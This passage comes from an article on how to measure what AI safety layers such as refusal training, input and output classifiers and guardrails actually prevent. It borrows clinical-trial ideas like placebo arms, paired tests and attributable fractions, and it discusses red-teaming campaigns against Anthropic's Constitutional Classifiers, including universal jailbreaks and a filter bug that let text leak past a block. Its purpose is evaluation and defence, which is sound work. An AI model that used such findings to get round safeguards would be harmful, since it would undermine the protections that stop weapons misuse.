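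The top row instead shows how many answers the filter would prevent if the model's refusals failed completely. The figure of 850 is probably too high, because disguised requests that get past the refusals may also get past the filter. The filter prevents 340 answers in one row and 850 in the other because it blocks some requests that the model's refusal training would also stop. How to divide the credit between the two is a separate problem.

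A helpful-only model is a useful baseline only if it is as capable as the normal model and doesn't refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes both conditions in its definition of a "pre-mitigation" model. It also points out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. In that case, there is no earlier version without refusals, and the developer has to make one. This seems feasible. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models to be helpful-only, refusals fell sharply and accuracy on a chemistry test held up.

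Labels for baseline models can be unreliable. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models as "without guardrails" although they persistently refused requests. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions without defining the term. If a baseline model still refuses some requests, its measured risk will be too low, and the safeguards will look less effective than they are.

### Publishing results from before and after mitigation

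Bowen and colleagues argue that AI companies should report safety tests of their models both before and after mitigation, which includes refusal training and filters. Pre-mitigation tests indicate how much harm somebody could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, while post-mitigation tests indicate whether the safeguards work against known attacks. In their early-2025 review, they found that companies rarely published both. They praised OpenAI's report on its o1 model for its detailed comparisons. Google, by contrast, had reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Outside evaluators also mostly tested post-mitigation models, possibly because they couldn't get access to other versions.

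Bowen and colleagues' case study covered four models, all now old. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated what each model knew from about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which the models almost never refused to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that sounded more like they came from someone seeking a weapon. A safety classifier rated 39 of the rewritten requests unsafe, and they measured how often each model complied with those 39.

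| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount of chemistry, but GPT-4o complied several times as often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 complied about equally often, but o1 would have been more useful to someone who got past its refusals. Neither column alone would show both differences. To turn the scores into advice, Bowen and colleagues set limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary in their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). By those limits, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, and o1 was acceptable behind a controlled interface as long as nobody could steal the model.

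The case study is a good argument for publishing both kinds of result, but it doesn't measure how much harm the safeguards prevented. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and compliance with open-ended requests are different outcomes, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The sample of 39 requests is also small, so a compliance rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 66%. Even if both results measured the same outcome precisely, they would show only the combined effect of refusal training and filters. To measure what a filter adds, readers would need a third result, from the model with refusal training but no filter.

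One objection to the proposal is that unguarded models are hazardous to create and share. Companies may face greater security risks if they have to make a helpful-only version outside their usual training process, and Bowen and colleagues themselves describe pre-mitigation models as prime targets for theft. They recommend strict security, with access for government agencies under confidentiality agreements. Companies could then tell the public only whether a model had crossed a given danger threshold. These measures would limit the number of people with access, but the developer would still have to create the model and keep it secure. The objection is weaker for tests of a filter alone, because the developer already has the model without the filter.

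A second objection is that one convincing argument for safety should be enough. For example, if a model can't help with a dangerous task, it may not matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests on a harmless model still indicate whether the same methods will work on a more dangerous successor.

European rules now include parts of the proposal. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers who choose to sign it agree to report to the EU's AI Office on how the risks with mitigations in place compare with those of the "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose full capabilities testers have tried to bring out. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". The code doesn't require developers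 to make one, and it exempts models that qualify as similarly safe to an accepted reference model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying law from August 2026.

### Sham layers

According to ICH, a placebo is meant to control for every influence except the drug's own action, not just for patients feeling better because they expect to. A sham safety layer would similarly have the side effects of a real one, such as delays and refused requests, but could not recognise harm.

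On the invented service, the filter blocks 5,845 of the million requests each week. A sham that blocked the same number at random would stop about 2 of the 400 harmful answers, so nearly all of the 340 that the filter stops reflect its ability to pick out harmful requests. Comparing with a sham is more informative when a layer blocks a large share of traffic. If a guardrail blocks 40% of all traffic and prevents 60% of harmful answers, random blocking at the same rate would have prevented 40% anyway. The evaluator has to include harmless requests, because on a test set made up entirely of attacks, a filter that stops 85% of them looks no better than a program that blocks 85% of everything.

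The delay a safety layer adds doesn't affect the results when an evaluator runs a fixed list of prompts, but it may cause live users to give up. A comparison with the layer off would count their abandoned attempts as a success for the layer. That is correct if the question is whether the layer reduces harm, but the operator might get part of that reduction more cheaply by just slowing the service down. To design a sham layer that only adds delay, an evaluator could use the latency ratio from *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, which is the guarded agent's average time per episode divided by that of the same agent with no guardrail. For a layer with a ratio of 1.5, the sham should make the agent take 50% longer.

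When a safeguard adds instructions to the model's prompt, the sham can be an unrelated instruction of about the same length. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a control for a reminder that warns models against seeing correlations that aren't there. In some tasks, the placeholder was a request for a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. Both texts changed the model's internal activity related to structure and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially increased activity related to analysis and causal reasoning, so the extra length alone couldn't account for that increase.

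*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a placebo to test whether written explanations improve the decisions of two language models. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 45.8% with a placebo explanation and 47.9% with a real one. The real explanation appears to add 2.9 points compared with no explanation and 2.1 points compared with the placebo, but neither kind of explanation had a statistically significant effect. The study could easily have missed differences of this size, because its smallest group had only 120 decisions.

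Shams can also cause harm. ICH gives the example of skin treatments, where the cream that carries the drug may have effects of its own. If the cream does damage, a drug that only cancels that damage will look beneficial next to the cream alone. ICH's solution is to add an untreated group. Random blocks might also provoke some harmful answers, which would make the real layer look too good. A third arm with no layer would show whether this happens.

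### Rival safeguards, earlier versions and other thresholds

Comparing a layer with a rival measures only its advantage over that rival. This is the right comparison for a buyer who has already decided to install something. To make it fair, evaluators should hold everything else constant. *StepGuard* (2026) does this in most of its tests by running the same agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with each guardrail in turn. It also tests a rival defence that is itself a specially trained model, Meta-SecAlign-70B. That comparison is harder to interpret because it presumably changes the agent as well as the safeguard.

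The choice of rival can matter more than the quality of the new layer. Kachuee and colleagues compared MAS-Guard with eight other defences. These are some of the results for GPT-5.6 Terra, where MAS-Guard's attack success rate was 4.8%:

| Compared with | Attack success rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Keeps the agent useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 27.1% | 22.3 points | 82% | |
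| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | 17.3 points | 78% | Yes |
| Delimiter | 9.0% | 4.2 points | 47% | No |
| FIDES | 8.2% | 3.4 points | 41% | No |

The last column shows whether the agent's success rate on harmless tasks stayed at or above the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded agent. Delimiter, which marks untrusted text, and FIDES, which keeps such text away from the part of the agent that plans, came closest to MAS-Guard on safety, but neither met that standard. Of the competitors that did, LlamaFirewall had the lowest attack success rate. MAS-Guard's advantage is therefore 3 points if the buyer would accept a less useful agent and 17 points if not.

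ICH also warns against testing the competing drug at too low a dose. The equivalent mistake with guardrails is to compare against a rival that the evaluator has set up badly or not adapted to the test. Kachuee and colleagues optimised MAS-Guard's prompts automatically and had an AI coding agent write its policies for each public benchmark, using the documentation and a separate set of sample cases. A fair test would give every rival similar preparation.

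Comparing a new layer only with an existing one can also make a useless layer look good. If a new filter and an old one let through equally few attacks, either both work or the attacks were too weak to succeed even without a filter. ICH calls a trial's ability to tell effective treatments from less effective ones its assay sensitivity. The OmniLeak test of GPT-5.6 Terra had almost no assay sensitivity, because attacks scored 0.1% or less with every defence and with no defence. Adding an unguarded arm shows whether the attacks were too weak. ICH recommends three-arm trials, which compare a new drug with both a placebo and an established drug, for the same reason.

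Assay sensitivity also limits how much worse a replacement filter may be in an equivalence test. Under ICH's rule, this allowance can't exceed the smallest effect that the established treatment reliably has. The invented filter lowers the attack success rate by only 1.7 points when it's placed in front of the safer model described earlier, which refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful attempts. With an allowance of 2 points, the operator could remove the filter and still pass the test.

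Comparing an updated layer with its previous version is useful for deciding whether to release the update. This comparison measures only the improvement, so a developer could report a 50% reduction every year while the total harm prevented grew by less each time. If harmful answers started at 40 per 100 attempts and halved every year, the updates would prevent 20, then 10, then 5. Both versions should receive the same requests over the same period. Using last year's figures for the old version would make this a historical comparison.

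Testing several thresholds is like running a dose-response trial, and it helps an operator decide how strict the filter should be. ICH advises including a zero dose in such trials, which here means a run with the filter off. If three thresholds all allow about 60 harmful answers a week, the filter may work well at every setting or make no difference at any of them, and the operator can tell which only by comparing them with that run.

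### Other models and no AI at all

People who can't get harmful help from one model may turn to another. In the invented example, 30% of people succeed with the unguarded model, 12% with the guarded one and 22% with a model that anyone can download. If everyone switched to the downloadable model when it worked better for them, the layer would lower the success rate by only 8 points, from 30% to 22%, and the 10-point gap between the guarded and downloadable models would not count as prevented harm. If nobody switched, the layer would lower the rate by the full 18 points.

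The EU code uses a similar comparison in its rules on model theft. Signatories don't have to protect a model to the code's standard if a more capable one is available for download. This reasoning is partly valid for safety layers, but it can also excuse every company from adding one. If ten companies offer equally capable unguarded models, each can correctly say that its own filter would prevent almost nothing, although ten filters together might prevent a great deal. The amount of harm a filter is estimated to prevent also changes whenever somebody releases a better open model.

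Comparing the guarded model with no AI shows how much risk the product still adds. Researchers get the figures from human uplift trials, in which some participants attempt a task with a model and others without. In this example, 12% succeed with the guarded model and 10% without any AI, so the model adds 2 percentage points. This comparison alone can't show whether the layer prevented any harm, because a model that was never dangerous would add just as little risk without a layer.

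An evaluator with all three figures can calculate how much of the model's added risk the layer removes. Let *U* be the risk with the unguarded model, *G* the risk with the guarded model and *N* the risk with no model. The unguarded model adds *U* − *N*, and the layer takes away *U* − *G*:

share of added risk removed = (*U* − *G*) / (*U* − *N*) = (30 − 12) / (30 − 10) = 90%

The plain relative reduction is (30 − 12)/30, or 60%. It is lower because its denominator includes the 10% of people who would succeed without AI, whom no safety layer could be expected to stop. The 90% figure is the better measure of how well the layer offsets the danger the model creates. The 60% figure describes how much less often people with the model succeed when the layer is in place.

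The two measures are identical when the event is a harmful answer from the model, because *N* is then zero. The formula is useful only for outcomes that can also happen without the model, such as completing a harmful task.

The share depends heavily on *N*, which in turn depends on what the group without the model is allowed to use. If those participants could search the web freely and 15% of them succeeded, the share would be 120%, meaning that people using the guarded model succeeded less often than people using ordinary tools. If they had few resources and only 5% succeeded, the share would be 72%. The share also becomes unstable when the unguarded model adds little risk, because the denominator is then close to zero.

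Sampling error is a problem even when the added risk is fairly large. With 100 people in each of the three groups, the 90% reduction in added risk would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 132%, compared with 36% to 84% for the relative reduction. Evaluators should therefore publish *U*, *G*, *N* and the number of people in each group, so readers can calculate either measure and its uncertainty.

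## Testing the same requests with and without the layer

To measure what a layer adds to the model's own refusals, an operator can send a fixed list of harmful requests through the system twice, once with the layer off and once with it on. This paired test comes close to showing both potential outcomes of the same request, and it doesn't expose live users to an unguarded model. Its main weakness is that the requests on the list may be quite unlike those that real attackers make.

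### Running the test

The evaluator first fixes the model version, system prompt, sampling settings, available tools, and the filter's version and threshold, so that the only difference between the two sets of runs is whether the layer is on. The evaluator should mix runs with and without the layer over the same days, because companies sometimes update hosted models without notice.

Each request should go through each arm several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Repeated runs also show what a persistent attacker could get. A request that succeeds on one run in five will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 89% of the time.

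If the layer only blocks, the evaluator can remove some of this randomness by generating each answer once and recording what the layer does with it. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025) compares several guardrails on the same answers in this way. Layers that change the prompt or send requests to another model still need separate runs.

Some output filters stop an answer partway through, when the user may already have read something harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) checked for this in filters Anthropic built for Claude. In 117 of about 10,000 attempts, the text before the block was already harmful. The grader should therefore judge exactly what the user would have seen.

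A grader who saw a standard block message would know which arm the answer came from. To keep the grading blind, software can first mark those messages as harmless, and the grader can then judge the remaining answers from both arms in shuffled order.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results, such as those from trying an old and a new filter on the same 200 harmful attempts. It uses only the requests whose outcome differs between the two arms.

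| | New filter: harmful answer | New filter: no harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter: harmful answer | 11 | 9 |
| Old filter: no harmful answer | 1 | 179 |

The old filter lets 20 harmful answers through and the new one lets 12 through. If *b* and *c* are the two counts of disagreements, here 9 and 1, the test statistic is:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (9 − 1)² / 10 = 6.4

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer. It gives about a 2% chance of a split this uneven if the filters are equally good. Treating the results as two separate samples of 200 would give a 14% chance instead, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the new filter was no improvement.

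*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares ten guard models using McNemar's test. Ten models make 45 pairs, so Young lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.11% to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones.

McNemar's test needs one outcome per request in each arm. If each request runs five times in each arm, the evaluator can instead calculate the difference between each request's two success rates and average those differences over all requests. The confidence interval should be based on how much the differences vary between requests, because running 1,000 requests five times doesn't provide 5,000 independent results.

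### Clustering and the rule of three

Test prompts usually come in families, such as many rewordings of one question or many questions with the same disguise. A filter that misses one member of a family will probably miss others, so additional members add less information than their number suggests. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

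Here *m* is the number of prompts per family and *ρ* is the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if family members are no more alike than other prompts and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With 1,000 prompts in 20 families of 50 and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, so the test is about as informative as 64 independent prompts. The confidence interval for an attack success rate of 6% runs from roughly 0% to 12%, instead of the 4.5% to 7.5% it would be if all 1,000 prompts were independent. Evaluators can get an interval that accounts for the correlation by repeatedly resampling whole families and recalculating the result.

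The risk may be above zero even when no attack in a test succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With no successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10 harmful answers a week on the invented chat service. If those 300 prompts belonged to 6 families with the same correlation as before, the upper limit would be about 15%.

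### Errors by the grader

Suppose the grader recognises 95% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and wrongly labels 2% of the other responses harmful (its false-positive rate). The measured attack success rate is then:

measured rate = 0.95 × true rate + 0.02 × (1 − true rate)

| | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer off | 40% | 39.2% |
| Layer on | 6% | 7.6% |
| Absolute reduction | 34 points | 31.6 points |
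| Relative reduction | 85% | 81% |

False positives cause most of the error. They hardly affect the unguarded arm, but they make up a quarter of the apparent successes in the guarded arm. With this grader, even a perfect layer would seem to prevent only 95% of harmful answers. If software counts the filter's blocks instead of passing them to the grader, the measured reduction rises to almost exactly 85%, because few harmless responses remain for the grader to mislabel.

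An evaluator who knows both error rates can also correct the measured rate. To do this, they subtract the false-positive rate from it and divide the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For the guarded arm, that is (7.58 − 2) / (95 − 2), or 6%. To find the error rates, people should label a random sample of answers from each arm separately, because the grader may be less accurate in one arm. Answers that get past a filter are often disguised, and a grader may miss them for the same reason the filter did. If the grader's sensitivity fell to 50% in the guarded arm, the measured reduction would be 88%, which is higher than the true reduction.

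Graders can fail in less obvious ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work by Sharma and colleagues, reports that the automated grader in a public challenge refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Sharma and colleagues also found that paid testers could score well by getting long answers full of loosely related technical detail, which were probably much less useful than their scores suggested.

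### The automated test of Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are input and output filters that Anthropic trains on examples written by a language model. The model works from a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Sharma and colleagues tested one version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using ten questions about chemical weapons. They generated the test prompts by combining published methods for getting past safeguards, methods from Anthropic's internal testing and automatic rewriting. They kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

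Anthropic puts the number of prompts at 10,000. The paper describes its main result as a test on held-out attacks, and its held-out set has 5,681 prompts that use methods absent from the filters' training data. An attack counted as successful if the answer wasn't a refusal, covered at least a quarter of the topics in a typical helpful-only answer, and was judged by a grading model to answer the original question.

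The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, an absolute reduction of 81.6 percentage points and a relative reduction of 95%. The attacks were machine-generated, targeted ten chemical-weapons questions, and had all already worked on a model without refusal training.

That selection affects the absolute reduction more than the relative reduction. If half of the original prompts had failed on the helpful-only model, and would also have failed on Claude, the success rates for the full set would have been about 43% and 2.2%. The absolute reduction would have halved to 41 percentage points, while the relative reduction would have stayed at 95%. Neither reduction would be a good estimate for real attackers, who might use different methods.

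The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow for claims about questions beyond the ten tested, because they were calculated as if the prompts were independent, when all of them are versions of those ten. Sharma and colleagues also set the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false blocks. If that dataset included the held-out prompts, the 4.4% is slightly too low.

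The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Their effect on harmless requests depended heavily on the subject:

| Harmless requests | Additional refusals or false blocks |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| 1,000 everyday chats about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26% |

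Anthropic says that the increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, was not statistically significant, but it calculated its error bars as if the two refusal rates came from separate samples. If the same 5,000 conversations went through both arms and the classifiers only ever added refusals, then all 19 changes were from answered to refused, and McNemar's test for paired data would leave little doubt that the increase was real.

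### A matched set of harmless requests

A paired test should also include harmless requests, so that evaluators can report false blocks alongside harm prevented. One large sample should come at random from ordinary traffic, to estimate how many users the filter will inconvenience. If the filter blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, a sample of 1,000 gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.9%, and a sample of 5,000 gives roughly 0.3% to 0.7%.

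The evaluator also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because ordinary traffic contains few hard cases. Kumar and colleagues, who work for Enkrypt AI and tested its guardrail among others, include such requests from subjects like medicine and law, where innocent questions often share vocabulary with dangerous ones. Ideally, each harmful request has a harmless partner on the same topic, of similar length and in the same format. If the harmful requests were rewritten automatically, their partners should be too, or a filter could score well by flagging anything that looks rewritten. The evaluator should report the false-block rate for these harmless requests separately, because it will usually be much higher than the rate for ordinary traffic.

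Measuring false blocks also requires running the requests without the layer, since the model may refuse some harmless ones by itself. In the everyday chemistry chats, Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4% that it would have answered, so only the 3.4% is due to the layer.

### Red-teaming the prototype

Fixed prompts don't test how attackers adapt to a filter, so Anthropic also paid people to attack an earlier prototype, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on all or nearly all questions. The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an average answer from a helpful-only model on a checklist of key details.

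Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate with the testers' self-reported hours, which may be too high. None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When answers had to match the helpful-only model's level of detail, no report answered more than five.

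The red-teamed prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38% increase in refusals comes from a later version, so it can't be combined with the red-teaming result. One report seemed to answer everything, but the tester was helped by a software error that let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) through after the filter had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier by itself wouldn't have revealed this error, so evaluators should test the system as deployed.

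In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge with eight chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. The participants had some help that real attackers would lack, including an automatic grader that checked their answers.

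### Replayed and adaptive attacks

The red-teaming had no control arm, because nobody spent comparable hours attacking Claude without the classifiers. To compare the defences, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random 10% of the testers' prompts on several versions of the system.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with trained refusals | about 14% |
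| Same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| Same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers reduced the success rate from 14% to 0.5%, a relative reduction of 96%. The absolute reduction was only 13.5 points, compared with 81.6 in the automated test. Even the helpful-only model gave few harmful answers, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. If they had been attacking the unguarded model, they could have asked more directly and would surely have succeeded more often.

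Replaying attacks thus favours whichever arm the attackers weren't trying to beat. These invented figures illustrate the problem:

| | Succeed with layer off | Succeed with layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written against the unguarded model | 40% | 6% |
| Attacks written against the guarded system | 25% | 18% |

Replaying the top row gives a relative reduction of 85%, and replaying the bottom row gives 28%. If testers can adapt to each arm, the relevant rates are 40% and 18%, a reduction of 55%. The 85% is still the right estimate for people who copy old attacks from the internet and give up if they fail, but the 55% is better for people who keep working until something succeeds.

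The evaluator can run an adaptive comparison by randomly assigning testers to the guarded or unguarded system and giving both groups the same questions, time, pay and feedback. If testers are scarce, each can attack both systems in random order, with different questions for each system. The analysis should treat each tester as a cluster, since one skilled person may account for most of the successes. Time to the first harmful answer is often a better outcome measure than the share of prompts that succeed, because a determined attacker may send hundreds of failed prompts before one works.

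Attack methods that get past a safety layer may also make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one attack method and to 49% with another. A layer that forces attackers to use such methods may therefore reduce harm even when the attacks succeed, which a simple count of successes would not show.

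### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues tested three new designs and a rebuilt version of the original one. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The two-stage version uses a filter that needs little compute to select conversations for a check that needs more. In the production system, the first stage is a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

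| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused | Compute cost, relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

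The rate for the production system is 73% below that for the original design, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the production system about 15% of the time. The testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of work on the production system. For the two-stage version, nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

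This was also not a paired test. The original design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between the campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers more guidance. It also stopped counting their queries against a limited allowance. The extra guidance would tend to raise the vulnerability rate, while the change to the allowance might lower it by encouraging testers to send more hopeless queries. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model matters little because the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

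The reductions in computation and refusals are much clearer. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the additional computation at about 1%, down from 23.7%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the rebuilt original system refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

### Prompts the filter hasn't seen

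If developers train a filter on public attack collections, deliberately or by accident, its score on those collections may be a poor guide to how well it handles new attacks. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

Young's overall figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. The drop therefore isn't explained by the different mix of prompts in the two sets, where the public set included hundreds of harmless prompts and 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful. The new prompts were also less explicit, so they may simply have been harder. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove that the model had seen the public prompts in training.

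Another model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young takes this as a sign that Granite copes better with unfamiliar attacks. But Granite also blocked about 26% of harmless prompts, compared with at most 9% for Qwen3Guard, and a filter that blocks more of everything will catch more new attacks without being any better at recognising them. Granite gave no usable verdict on more than a third of the harmful prompts, and Young counted these as errors. In a real product, their effect would depend on whether the software blocks or allows a request without a usable verdict.

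Evaluators should keep some attack families out of the filter's training and tuning and report results for them separately. They should also avoid testing only on past failures, because this can exaggerate an improvement. They need to add new attacks from time to time, because a private test set becomes less useful as developers use it to improve the filter.

### The AI Security Institute's principles

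The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what assumptions this involves.
2. List the planned safeguards. These include measures that stop users from getting harmful behaviour from the system, measures that keep attackers from using it at all, and measures that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
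3. Gather evidence from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new attacks can make an old result obsolete.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain the decision in writing so that others can criticise it.

A paired test is part of the third step, but its design depends on the first. If the requirement is to stop novices from getting chemical-weapons instructions, the requests, the attackers' skill and the definition of success should all reflect that. A developer could show that the system meets the requirement by testing it only with the layer, but would still need to test it without the layer to attribute the result to the layer.

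The institute's follow-up work measures safeguards by the effort needed to evade them. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), experts choose a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-team member tries to get the model to fulfill them, which produces a curve relating hours spent to requests fulfilled. The developer adjusts the curves for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, and fits a smooth trend. If other testers did the same with the layer off, the gap between the two trends would show how many hours the layer adds for an attacker.

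According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, the institute's own testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak. They have needed longer as safeguards have improved, but they have found some way past the safeguards of every system they have tested.

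## Dividing the credit among several layers

Most products have several safeguards, and a developer deciding which one to improve or remove needs to know what each contributes. So far, the invented chat service has had a single filter that cuts harmful answers from 400 to 60 a week. Suppose instead that it has an input filter and an output filter that together achieve the same reduction. The table gives the number of harmful answers a week with each combination of filters.

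| | Output filter off | Output filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter off | 400 | 120 |
| Input filter on | 100 | 60 |

The input filter alone prevents 300 harmful answers (75%), and the output filter alone prevents 280 (70%). These percentages add to 145%, but the two filters together prevent only 340 answers (85%). If neither filter affects how the other works, 240 of the 340 are answers that either filter would stop on its own, so adding the separate effects counts them twice. Only the input filter stops another 60, and only the output filter stops the remaining 40.

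### Credit in each order

The credit each filter gets depends on which one the operator adds first.

| | Input filter | Output filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter first | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Output filter first | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| Average of both orders | 180 | 160 | 340 |

Evaluations often report results for only one order of the layers. In the replay test by Sharma and colleagues, for example, the output classifier came second and cut the attack success rate only from 2% to 0.5%. If they had tested it alone, the drop might have been much larger.

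Epidemiologists call these step-by-step shares sequential attributable fractions. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define them using potential outcomes:

sequential fraction = (risk without the earlier factors − risk without those factors and this one) / current risk

Each risk in the numerator is for a hypothetical population in which the factors never existed. For the filters, the "factor" is the lack of a filter, and the current risk is the risk with neither filter. The fractions are 75% for the input filter and 10% for the output filter if the input filter comes first, or 15% and 70% if the output filter does. They add up to 85% in both orders because each step starts from the risk left by the previous one.

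Removing one risk factor can also change another. Better diets prevent some strokes directly, which leaves fewer for blood pressure treatment to prevent, but they also lower blood pressure. Ferguson and colleagues say that the usual calculations include only the direct effect. Filters may have a similar problem. An input filter lets fewer harmful requests reach the output filter, but it may also lead attackers to disguise their requests, which could make the answers harder for the output filter to recognise.

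The average attributable fraction is the mean over every possible order. Game theorists use the same rule, called the Shapley value, to divide a group's winnings among its members. Ferguson and colleagues applied it to ten risk factors for stroke, using a random sample of 10,000 of the 3.6 million possible orders. High blood pressure got 23.0% and physical inactivity 19.5%, out of a total of 88.6%. When they ignored the effects of risk factors on one another, inactivity's share fell to 16.5%, although the total stayed the same. All of these estimates rely on an assumed diagram of causes, which Ferguson and colleagues describe as a rough approximation at best, but an evaluator who can switch filters on and off doesn't need such a diagram.

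Averages are convenient for sharing out credit but a poor guide to decisions. Removing the output filter would add only 40 harmful answers a week, although its average credit is 160. The average also depends on how the developer divides the system into layers. If the operator installed a second, identical copy of the input filter, each copy would get a credit of 110 and the output filter's credit would fall from 160 to 120, although the service would be no safer.

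Fractions may also fail to add up because their denominators differ. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two harmful exposures and nobody who has both. The separate fractions, 17% and 37.5%, add up to more than the combined 44% because each calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total. With all cases in the denominator, the fractions are 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%. An operator with different filters on different interfaces should divide each filter's effect by the harm across the whole service.

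### Factorial designs

A factorial design tests every on/off combination, so two filters need four groups. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands for factorial trials*, point out that "the effect of treatment A" is ambiguous in such a trial until the researchers say what happens with treatment B. For the two filters, the possible questions have very different answers:

| Question | Groups to compare | Harmful answers prevented |
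|---|---|---|
| What does the input filter do alone? | Input filter only, neither | 300 |
| What does it add to the output filter? | Both, output filter only | 60 |
| What does the output filter do alone? | Output filter only, neither | 280 |
| What does it add to the input filter? | Both, input filter only | 40 |
| What do they do together? | Both, neither | 340 |

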